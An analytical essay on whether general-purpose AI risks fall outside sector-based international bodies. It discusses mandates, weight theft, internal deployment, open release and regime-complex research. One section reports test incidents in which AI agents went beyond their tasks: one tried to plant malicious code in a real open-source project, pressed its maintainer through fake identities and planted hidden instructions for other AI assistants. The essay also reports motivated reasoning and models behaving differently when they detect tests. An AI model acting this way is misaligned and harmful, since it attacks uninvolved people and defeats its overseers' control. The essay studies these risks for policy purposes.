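# Do general-purpose AI capabilities fall through the gaps of sector-by-sector international governance?

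## What is sector-by-sector international governance, and what claim is being tested?

Sector-by-sector international governance gives each field of activity its own international body. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for civil flights. The World Health Organization (WHO) deals with health, the Basel Committee with banking supervision, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons with one class of weapon. Each is a sectoral body, meaning an international organisation or forum whose mandate covers one field. A body's mandate is the subjects and powers that its member states have given it.

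General-purpose AI models fit this division badly. One model can do many tasks, so a hospital and a bank can both build products on it. It can also acquire a dangerous ability during training, such as breaking into computer networks, before anyone has chosen a use that would place it in a sector. Critics of the divided system say such abilities fall through its gaps. That phrase covers several different complaints, some much easier to prove than others.

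### Why mandates follow sectors

International bodies have only the powers that states give them. The International Court of Justice explained this in 1996, after the WHO's member states voted to ask it whether using nuclear weapons in war would be illegal, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three. According to the United Nations' summary of the case, *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the judges reasoned that states have a general competence, while international organisations are governed by a "principle of speciality", which means that their founders give them powers for a common purpose and that purpose limits those powers. The WHO could deal with the health effects of a nuclear war and take measures beforehand to protect people. Whether the attack was lawful did not affect that work, so the question lay outside the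 WHO's mandate.

A body may therefore have a mandate over a harm but not over its source. Nuclear weapons were still covered, because the judges placed armaments and the use of force with the United Nations itself, which has general powers. They described the agencies around it as having "sectorial" powers. Showing that the WHO lacks a mandate is thus not enough to show a gap, since another body may hold it. The limits of a mandate are also open to argument. The Court accepted that organisations can have implied powers, which their founding treaties do not mention but which they need to fulfil their purposes. Judge Weeramantry, dissenting, thought the question fell squarely within the WHO's work, because planning and prevention are part of any health authority's job.

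States tend to draw these limits around sectors because shared interests and expertise are easiest to find there. For example, aviation officials from two hostile countries still want their aircraft to land safely. Sectors also need different kinds of rules. In the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), a working group of more than 40 UN entities gave this reason for calling sector-specific guidance "key" to governing AI.

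The arrangement works best in civil aviation. States founded ICAO under a 1944 convention, and 193 now belong to it. Governments agree on technical standards there and write them into their own law. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes interpreting and applying the standards as "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities". An aircraft on an international flight must carry a certificate of airworthiness from the country that registered it. Other countries must accept the certificate if the requirements for issuing it meet the international minimum, and a country that departs from a standard must notify ICAO.

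Aviation rules apply long before anyone boards, covering the aircraft's airworthiness and the licences of the people who fly and repair it. They can start this early because an aircraft has one purpose, which everybody knows from the first drawing. Sectoral governance can therefore start early, but it arrives late when nobody yet knows which sector a technology belongs to.

In October 2025, for example, ICAO's Assembly endorsed a task force on AI in aviation security, which ICAO said would emphasise certification and methods for evaluating performance. A model falls within that remit once someone wants to use it in aviation security, such as to screen luggage. The UN working group had a related worry about borrowing from aviation, shipping and nuclear energy to govern AI, because the audit systems in those fields deal with specific subject areas, whereas AI systems are decentralised.

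### One model from training to use

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal idea of general-purpose AI to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of tasks competently and can be built into many downstream products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

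Developers train a general-purpose AI model before anyone builds products on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, they start by collecting and cleaning an enormous body of data. They then run the main training for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives the model broad knowledge, and refine it with further rounds of training. The model's abilities form during this process. Every product built on the model inherits them, as Schwab and colleagues point out, and no single product reveals them all.

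The company tests the model during and after training, partly to find dangerous abilities, but it will not find them all. New abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. For example, large language models' skill at writing computer code surprised their developers, according to *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025). Tests before release are also a poor guide to what a model does in the world, a problem the Safety Report calls the "evaluation gap".

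Next, the company may use the model within its own organisation. This is called internal deployment, whether or not the company ever releases the model to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have access to the company's code and be able to launch new training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them.

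If the developer releases the model, it either sells access over the internet or lets anyone download the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Other firms then combine the model with filters, tools and an interface to make a product. (The Safety Report's example is GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, the system around it.) One firm builds an assistant for radiologists, and another builds a fraud detector for banks. A radiologist then opens the assistant and asks about a scan. The model acquires a use case, a particular task in a particular setting, only with these products. In practice, the stages overlap, and developers often build products of their own before release.

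Training, testing, securing and releasing a model are upstream activities, while using it in products and services is downstream. Internal deployment is hard to classify because it is a kind of use. Kwon and Casper place it upstream of external release because companies use internal systems to build their next public ones, which seems right. Internal deployment also falls outside any sector that an international body would recognise, unless AI development itself counts as one.

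A sectoral rule normally starts to apply at the last two stages, integration and use. A health body, for example, has nothing medical to examine until the assistant for radiologists exists. The best counts of where duties fall come from domestic law. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. The duties these jurisdictions had imposed fell on organisations that deploy, buy or distribute AI products, or on firms that regulators already supervised. Prohibitions dealt with what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do. Outside the EU, none had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, and provides no direct evidence about international bodies. The findings do suggest a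 habit of lawmaking. Kwon and Casper's explanation is that lawmakers took from product regulation the assumptions that risk comes from customers' use and that duties begin when a product enters the market.

Exceptions include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both explicitly address internal use, although neither defines key terms such as "extensively". The EU's AI Act mentions systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but whether this wording brings internal deployment under the Act is still an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). All three are general AI laws, each from a single jurisdiction, and they show that lawmakers can write upstream rules when they don't legislate by sector.

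### The weak, middle and strong claims

The weak claim is that general-purpose AI makes coordination harder, and hardly anyone disputes it. Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how governments put AI on the agendas of existing organisations and also created new forums for AI alone, without any comprehensive framework to coordinate them. Researchers call a set of overlapping institutions with no common superior a regime complex. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of an advisory body to the Secretary-General, warns that the world would lack a coherent approach to a "general-purpose technology" unless the UN had a dedicated focal point for it. Kerry and colleagues concede that the many efforts can look "confusing, incoherent, or conflicting", but defend the division anyway. The weak claim therefore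 settles little, because a system can be hard to coordinate and still be the best one available.

The middle claim is that some serious risks are not the responsibility of any international body until somebody uses the model. These are risks before use, meaning they exist once a developer has trained a model, even if nobody has released it or given it a use case. A single international body with real powers over training, testing or security would largely refute the claim, but a forum where governments only discuss those subjects would not. National laws don't refute it either, though they may make it matter less.

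A defender of the present system can accept the middle claim but argue that a body acting at the point of use may still be early enough, because most harm reaches people through some use. This argument holds up fairly well for a faulty diagnostic tool, which harms patients one at a time and which a regulator can take off the market. It is much weaker for a model whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall them. It fails for a model that its developer only uses in-house, because that model may never trigger a sectoral rule.

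The strong claim is that no arrangement of sectoral bodies could close these gaps. Present-day failures can't prove this, however many there are, because the claim covers every possible arrangement, and a single workable design would refute it. Kerry and colleagues list UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three founders of OpenAI among those who have called for a central body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Someone can want a central body without holding the strong claim, if they think only that it would do the job better. Kerry and colleagues consider consolidation premature and ill-suited to such a varied and fast-moving technology. They prefer a network of bodies, in which others can carry on when one fails. The UN's advisers also chose a network, with a small AI office in the Secretariat as "glue", but added that the calculation might change if the risks became more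 acute.

The answer depends on what counts as a sectoral arrangement. If states gave the WHO new powers over AI, or made it share information with ICAO, the arrangement would still be sectoral. A new body for AI models themselves would not be, because its mandate would cover one technology in every field. The strong claim would be correct if only such a body could close the gaps.

### Three kinds of failure, four questions

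"Gap" is a loose word as well, and three invented cases show how much it can hide.

A company trains a model that can find and exploit flaws in the control software of power stations, and keeps it on its own poorly protected servers. International energy bodies have the authority to set rules for power stations, but no international body can regulate the company. This is a coverage gap, meaning a risk that no body has a mandate to address, or that the body with the mandate has no means to act on.

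An aviation rule requires airlines to keep all recordings from an AI cockpit assistant for two years, so that investigators can replay them after an accident. A privacy rule from another body requires airlines to delete voice recordings after thirty days. Both bodies have acted within their mandates, but their rules overlap and conflict, so an airline cannot obey both.

Suppose a health body requires hospitals to keep a backup for their AI dispatch system, and a telecommunications body requires phone companies to keep one for their AI network controller. Inspectors approve both backups. But the hospitals' backup depends on the phone network, the phone companies' backup runs on the same model as the dispatch system, and one bad update brings everything down at once. This is a coordination failure, a bad result that occurs even though each body does its part, because nobody manages how the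 parts fit together.

A coverage gap calls for a new mandate or new means, a conflict for a decision about which rule prevails, and a coordination failure for someone responsible for comparing information across institutions. More coordination cannot close a coverage gap when no institution has the necessary power.

Four questions help to sort real cases, whether the technology is AI or something older.

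1. Did any body have a mandate over the source of the danger? The WHO's experience in 1996 is the warning here: a mandate over the effects is not enough.
2. Could it see the danger? A public release produces user reports, outside research and press coverage. Internal deployment produces none of these, as Kwon and Casper note, so regulators depend on what the company tells them. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.
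3. Could it act in time? A body may have the right powers and need years to use them. With downloadable weights, the chance to prevent their spread ends on the day of release.
4. Did the bodies' rules work together?

If the answer to the question about mandates is no, there is a coverage gap. There is also a coverage gap if the answer is yes but the body could not detect the danger or act in time, because a mandate does not protect people if the body lacks the means to carry it out. If the answer to the question about the rules is no, that points to a conflict or a coordination failure, and the same case can easily involve a coverage gap too.

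## Which AI risks arise before a model has any particular use?

The middle claim holds only if a model poses serious risks before anyone builds a product on it. Otherwise, sectoral bodies would lose nothing by waiting for the product. There are five main candidates for such risks. Thieves can copy the model's weights. The model can do harm during testing. Its developer can use it in-house, for instance to build a stronger one. It can have abilities that help attackers in many sectors at once. Finally, the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download.

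### Why developers do not know everything a model can do

Developers don't choose a model's abilities one by one. In the main training run, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text, and it picks up whatever abilities help it do so. In later rounds, developers reward it for completing tasks such as repairing software. A model that can find flaws and fix them can usually also find flaws to exploit, even if nobody wanted it to have that skill.

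Testing misses some of these abilities partly because testers can only look for what they have thought of. They can also run out of sufficiently hard tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the American company Anthropic released the model. Mythos 5 completed some that no public model METR had evaluated had completed, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed other evidence to reach that judgment, including information from Anthropic.

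A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which the International AI Safety Report says models now do more often. Anthropic has far better access to its models than any regulator does, but its *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among other limitations, that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

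Progress is still partly predictable. METR found Mythos 5 roughly in line with the existing trend, so forecasters may be able to estimate how capable the next model will be overall, but they can't say which specific tasks it will be able to do. An aviation body that wants to know whether a model can interfere with air traffic control learns little from a trend line for software tasks.

### Theft of the weights

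A model's weights are computer files, so anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's filters. The developer can't monitor the people using that copy or close their accounts. Developers save versions of the weights throughout training, so a theft can happen before testing has finished. The damage to other people comes later, when the thief uses the model, but the developer can no longer prevent it once the weights have been copied.

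No sectoral rule applies at that moment. ICAO's security standards protect airports and aircraft, and banking supervisors look at banks' computers, so neither covers an AI developer's servers. Some general laws do apply. Stealing the weights is a crime in most countries, and the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its parties to outlaw unauthorised access to computers. But the convention is aimed at thieves and does not specify how well developers must guard their files. California's SB 53 comes closer by requiring large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, though it is only one state's law.

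A sectoral regulator that waits for a use case would, in effect, be waiting for the thief to launch a product.

### Harm during testing

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, was comparing two "cyber ranges". These are simulated networks in which an AI agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

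In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It used fake identities it had created to press the maintainer to approve the code. It also tried to get other people's AI coding assistants to follow hidden instructions. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it reported that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

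Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but the test conditions made deception easier. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, both common practice in such tests. It had no system designed to monitor the runs live. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

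Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it may have mistaken them for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published by AISI in October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

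After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample the researchers observed when it was left to continue the task. Even when they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A simple factual mistake is therefore not a good explanation. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", because the model's invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that let it continue.

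They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer. Both the high and low figures are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Newer Anthropic models scored much lower than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested.

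The July incident shows harm outside ordinary deployment, but not necessarily before it, since AISI says only that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it used. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides a clearer case of harm before release. It covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it only in August, because a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

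So for about seven months, even the developer did not know. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's test incidents had different causes but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them.

Harm can therefore arise as early as the test itself. No sectoral rules yet applied to AISI's exercise because it used a simulated network rather than a bank, hospital or airline. AISI found the problem, stopped the runs within about an hour and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind.

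### Use inside the company

Developers can start using a model internally as soon as training has produced a useful version, and sometimes they plan no wider release. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to ship, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Access before or outside a public release can also extend well beyond a small research team. For example, the contractor programme mentioned in that article's title included roughly 50,000 people.

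Internal deployment creates two different dangers. One is that a model with access to the company's systems will do there what Mythos 5 did in the test. The direct evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models as coding assistants inside an AI lab in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and confirmed no case of a model sabotaging research. But in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

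The other danger is that the company uses its models to build more capable ones. Faster research harms nobody by itself, but it gives everyone else less time to prepare, including sectoral bodies that may need years to agree on a standard. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the document, where it called an overall speedup of more than two plausible. METR reviewed the private version and concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

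The fullest evidence on how far an outsider could check any of this comes from METR's work at Anthropic, and it is mixed. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because it found the safeguards or alignment training persuasive. METR thought the company's report fell far short of what anyone would need to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

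The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal report, so they assessed its argument and did not run their own inspection. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

METR got deeper access for its next project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the public saw less of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. That may well be true, but readers, including foreign governments, still have to rely on METR's word.

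More access would not fully solve the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An international inspector with a legal right of entry would face the same difficulty, whether from a sectoral body or a central one.

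Harm can begin when a company first uses a model internally. No sectoral rule applies at that point, and perhaps none ever will. Rules that start at public release also come too late to cover internal use, which is one reason METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of a single model at its release. Companies' own rules don't reliably fill this gap. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

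### Abilities that help attackers in many sectors

Hospitals, banks and airlines run much of the same software. Anthropic says that in one of its four incidents, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. If this kind of attack, known as a supply-chain attack, succeeds, it can reach organisations in every sector without the attacker having to choose one. A weakness in shared cryptography, such as those that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, can also expose organisations in every sector.

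The ability exists once training has produced it. Harm can begin as soon as a person or an AI agent uses it against a real target, which can happen before release, as it did in the test incidents. But sectoral rules may already cover the target. A bank has to protect its systems whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign intelligence service or an AI agent, and its supervisor can enforce that duty without assessing any AI model.

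These rules don't cover AI developers, so a banking supervisor cannot require a developer to test for the ability or to warn banks before release. The supervisor may not learn that the ability exists until the attacks start, and the health and aviation authorities may be in the same position at the same time.

### Open release of the weights

The International AI Safety Report explains that users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring them. Misuse can therefore cause harm on the day of release. If a tester discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can publish a warning or a safer version but cannot recall the original.

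Sectoral rules apply only after an open model is released, and only to some of the people who build on it. A company that turns the model into a medical device has to satisfy medical regulators, just as it would with a closed model, but a person who runs it at home to write malicious software has no product to submit to anyone. Open release also has large benefits, since it lets researchers examine a model and lets poorer countries and small firms use one without depending on a foreign supplier. A regulator would have to weigh those benefits against the risk before release.

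### The case for putting the rules where people use models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that people who try to secure the model are looking for safety in the wrong place. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) and *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that danger depends on who is using a model, for what purpose and against what defences. In their example, a persuasive email may be honest marketing or the start of a fraud, and a model given only the request cannot distinguish the two. An email provider can look at the sender, the links and the pattern of messages, so it has a much better chance of stopping the fraud. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can misuse.

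They also distinguish a model's ability from its power. A model does damage only if somebody gives it access to money, machines or networks, and people can limit, monitor and withdraw that access. They expect adoption in high-stakes work to take years or decades, because organisations will first demand proof of reliability in less important tasks. They would rather make society resilient, with many separate defences that don't all fail together, than try to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so restriction would be hard to enforce. It would also concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave everyone else badly prepared when the restriction failed.

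This is a good defence of sectoral governance. An aviation regulator knows cockpits and a health regulator knows hospitals, and neither has to guess everything a model could do. Narayanan and Kapoor want sector-specific rules for companies that compete by neglecting safety. They would not leave developers entirely alone, since they also support transparency and incident reporting.

The AISI incident partly supports them. Mythos 5 could act against real people because AISI had given it internet access and removed the filters, and a careful human reviewer stopped the malicious code. AISI's remedies, such as tighter network controls and live monitoring, also mostly address context.

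Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that rules should follow the context of use, but sectoral bodies still miss some of the most important contexts. No sectoral body supervises a test environment or a developer's internal network. Narayanan and Kapoor explain quite well what to control during testing and internal deployment, but they give no reason to think that the present bodies can control it.

Defenders of sector-by-sector governance have a better reply to the concern that AI is speeding up research. A lab may double its pace while hospitals and airlines continue to adopt AI slowly, which would still leave their regulators time. The METR figures cover work inside one company, so they can't refute this. The reply is weaker when the risk comes from attackers, who don't have to wait for certification before using AI.

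How much the theft of a model matters depends largely on how soon others could build an equivalent. If they need only a few months, the thief gains little and society must prepare for widespread access anyway, but if they need years, good security gives defenders that much longer to prepare. Either way, no regulator supervises the thief's use of the model, so the sectoral system can help only through the defences of the people and organisations it is used against.

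The objection is strongest for attacks across many sectors, because somebody has to repair the hospital's software however the attacker found the flaw, and the hospital's regulator can insist on it. It is weaker on timing, because defenders need early warning of a new ability and the developer is often the only one who can give it. The objection also holds only partly for open release. Once the weights are public, resilience is almost the only defence left, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to want more of it. They are also right that a regulator should ask how much a model adds to what attackers can already get, which may be little for most open models. But no sectoral body is responsible for asking this before release, which is necessary for the rare model that adds a lot.

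| Risk | Earliest moment of harm | Has a sectoral rule begun to apply? | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Control ends when a thief copies the files; harm to others begins when the thief uses them | No, apart from rules on victims' own defences | Partly: it holds best if others could soon build an equivalent model |
| Harm during testing | During the test, possibly before release | No | It holds for the cause, since access mattered; it fails as a defence of sectoral bodies |
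| Internal deployment | First use inside the company | No, and perhaps never | Mostly not, though slow adoption elsewhere may give regulators time |
| Attack abilities across sectors | First use against a real target, possibly during testing | Yes for the targets' defences; no for the model | Largely, except for early warning |
| Open release of weights | Day of release, with the first misuse | Not to the release; later to some products | Yes after release; not for the decision to release an unusually dangerous model |

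## What does research on overlapping institutions predict?

Political scientists have a good account of what happens when several international bodies deal with the same subject. They can say much less about subjects that no international body covers, which may include the testing and internal use of AI models.

### Five sets of rules for the same seeds

The idea of a regime complex comes from Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), which traced the rules on who may own the useful genetic material in seeds and wild plants. For most of history nobody owned it. A farmer could own a particular plant, but anyone could take a cutting and breed from it. In the 1970s and 1980s, genetic engineering made this material look far more valuable. Seed and drug companies wanted patents on the products they developed from it, while developing countries, which had many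 of the useful wild plants, wanted control over them and a share of the profits.

By the mid-1990s, five institutions or agreements each governed part of the subject:

- A 1961 convention known as UPOV gave plant breeders rights over new varieties.
- The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) hosted agreements on crop resources.
- An international network of research centres ran gene banks that were open to everyone.
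- The World Trade Organization (WTO) required its members to protect intellectual property, including new plant varieties.
- The Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each state's control over its own wild plants and required governments to share the benefits of using them.

These rules conflicted at the gene banks, which had always given samples to anyone, while the biodiversity convention now let each country control access to its plants. Keeping samples collected before the 1992 convention apart from later ones was expensive, and it made little sense for modern crops, which combine dozens of strains from different places. Governments took about ten years to find a solution, a 2002 treaty that put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a shared pool.

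No higher authority could settle the conflict sooner. The WTO has more political weight than the biodiversity convention, but international law gives their treaties equal status. Lawyers have principles for such cases, such as that a later treaty prevails over an earlier one, but these are vague enough that they often disagree about the result.

The WTO and the convention had broadly the same members, so this was not simply a quarrel between two groups of countries. Trade ministries dominated the WTO and environment ministries dominated the convention. The same government could therefore support contradictory rules in different meetings. *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* (De Bièvre and Thomann, 2010) also includes the specialisation of government agencies among the reasons states move between forums.

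States exploited the contradictions too. In 1983, developing countries used the FAO, where they had a majority, to declare all plant genetic resources a common heritage, including varieties that companies had bred. This contradicted the breeders' rights in UPOV. Raustiala and Victor call this tactic "strategic inconsistency", deliberately writing a conflicting rule to force a renegotiation. The United States preferred the trade talks, where it could offer market access in return for stronger patents.

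When negotiators couldn't agree, they wrote vague text. The WTO agreement let countries protect plant varieties with patents or an "effective" system of their own. It left the details to a review due in 1998, which had barely begun by the end of 2003.

Raustiala and Victor chose an unusually intricate case, plant genes, and did not claim to have a full theory, so we can't infer from their study how often overlap between institutions causes this much trouble.

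### When overlap beats a single treaty

In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) think that people who conclude governments should have negotiated one treaty often make the wrong comparison. They accept that a single regime would probably be better if it were effective, legitimate and adaptable. But they consider such a regime politically impossible for climate change, so they compare the existing complex with the single treaty that governments might actually sign.

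They explain the climate complex partly by the variety of problems involved, since cutting emissions, paying for adaptation and assessing the science are different tasks with different supporters. The states that care most also form small clubs, whose benefits they would rather not share with others. Early movers such as the European Union build institutions around their own approach and then resist changing them.

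A loose set of institutions lets countries join different agreements and lets people try several approaches when nobody knows which will work. A single institution with a monopoly can prevent this. For example, Kazakhstan tried for over a decade to join the countries with emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol so that it could take part in carbon markets, but the treaty's procedures kept it out.

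A complex does not always bring these benefits. Keohane and Victor propose six criteria for judging one: whether its parts fit together, whether its decision-makers answer to anyone, and whether its rules work, are clear, can last and keep up with the science. The climate institutions of 1997 to 2008 did badly on all six. The argument therefore supports only a well-run complex, and defenders of the present AI arrangements would still have to show that those arrangements are well run.

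The argument is also hard to apply to AI. Cuts in emissions add up, so a club of willing countries does some good even if the others stay out. Keohane and Victor contrast this with proposals to cool the planet by deflecting sunlight, which one country might do alone. There, governments have to stop a few actors instead of persuading everybody to contribute. Dangerous AI models look more like the sunlight problem. If nine developers guard a dangerous ability well and a tenth publishes it, the nine have at most delayed its spread. Letting countries choose their own commitments is much less attractive when one gap can undo the protection provided by the others.

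### How overlap does harm

Alter and Meunier introduce a set of studies on trade, refugees, defence and other subjects in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009), and report that overlap has both helpful and harmful effects. They expect overlap to matter little when states broadly agree, because states quickly resolve conflicts between the rules. When states disagree, they can use the overlap against each other.

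**Forum shopping** means choosing, from several institutions that can deal with a matter, the one most likely to give the result one wants. It requires at least two such institutions, a party free to choose between them, and some reason to expect different results.

A member of a regional trade agreement can often take a complaint either to a regional panel or to the WTO. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that governments choose with future disputes in mind as well as the present one. A regional ruling sets a precedent for relations with a few neighbours, while a WTO ruling bears on trade with every member, so it may later help the winner against other countries or help them against the winner. In two disputes Busch examines, Mexico took American restrictions on its brooms to a panel under the North American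 Free Trade Agreement, and the United States took Canada's treatment of foreign magazines to the WTO, where a win could also be useful against other governments that protect their publishers.

Forum shopping does the most damage when the government choosing the forum is the one being monitored. Judith Kelley, in the collection that Alter and Meunier introduce, found that governments invited the election monitors they expected to be most lenient. When monitors disagreed, governments could quote the more favorable report to defend a suspect election. But forum shopping may be rarer than its prominence in the literature suggests, because Christina Davis, another contributor, thinks scholars overestimate how often states have a real choice. In *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, Davis (2009) argues that the rules partly determine where states take trade issues, since WTO limits on coercion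 outside the organization steer the hardest issues into it, while countries settle easier ones between themselves.

**Regime shifting** is more ambitious, since it aims to change the rules and not just to win a case. Laurence Helfer's study of intellectual property gives the standard example, which Alter and Meunier summarise. After losing the argument over patents at the WTO, developing countries moved the subject to bodies with other priorities, such as the World Health Organization, and encouraged them to weigh patents against public health. They then used the resulting statements and rules to negotiate exceptions at the WTO. The WTO agreement did not change fundamentally, but these countries gained more flexibility than American and European industries wanted.

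This requires a second body with different priorities and a way to make its decisions count in the original one. Whether it does harm depends on what the coalition wants. Poor countries used it to get cheaper medicines. Alexander Betts writes in the same collection that European governments used migration forums to keep potential refugees from reaching their territory, which let them avoid their obligations under refugee law without changing that law.

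In **competitive regime creation**, a dissatisfied coalition that can't get what it wants from any existing body sets up a new institution to challenge the old one. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, treat this and regime shifting as ways for such coalitions to combine threats to leave, pressure from inside and the creation of alternatives. The coalition also needs enough members and the resources to set up an institution from scratch.

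The new body does not always become a serious rival. After rejecting the Kyoto Protocol, the United States launched the Asia-Pacific Partnership, a six-country club meant to develop low-carbon technology outside the Protocol. Keohane and Victor report that it never fulfilled its potential, partly because people in the American government were hostile to the effort and other countries doubted its promises. But even a weak rival can divide attention and let a government say it is already cooperating elsewhere.

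### How overlapping bodies learn to work together

Rivalry between international bodies can end in a division of labour. When two bodies regulate the same subject and most countries belong to both, those countries have to live with any contradictions between the two sets of rules. If they value both bodies, they have a reason to press each to concentrate on what it does best. Climate governance has a similar division: one body assesses the science, another hosts the main negotiations, and the World Bank helps to manage the money. But governments planned some of this from the start, so competition can't account for all of it.

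Competition leads international bodies to specialise only if their memberships overlap, the subject can be divided into separate tasks, and no powerful member is determined to make one body win. European defence didn't meet the last condition, because Britain wanted NATO to come first and France wanted the European Union's own arrangements to. Stephanie Hofmann found that the EU largely copied NATO, though building complementary abilities would have been more efficient. Election monitors also duplicated effort, crowding into capitals because the press was there. But Kelley thinks competition brought in more money and people, and that fewer governments might have admitted monitors if the UN had run all the monitoring.

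Another solution is deference, where one body accepts another's decisions on part of a subject. The WTO, for example, presumes that a country's food safety measure is lawful if it conforms to the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN food standards body. Negotiators can also write deference into a treaty through a "savings clause", which leaves the rules of an older treaty intact, although Raustiala and Victor note that lawyers dispute whether these clauses have much effect.

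Deference works only if states agree about who should lead and there is a body worth deferring to. Without such a body, deference can hide a gap in regulation. If a health body leaves questions about AI models to a technology forum that has no powers, the two do not conflict, but nobody regulates the models.

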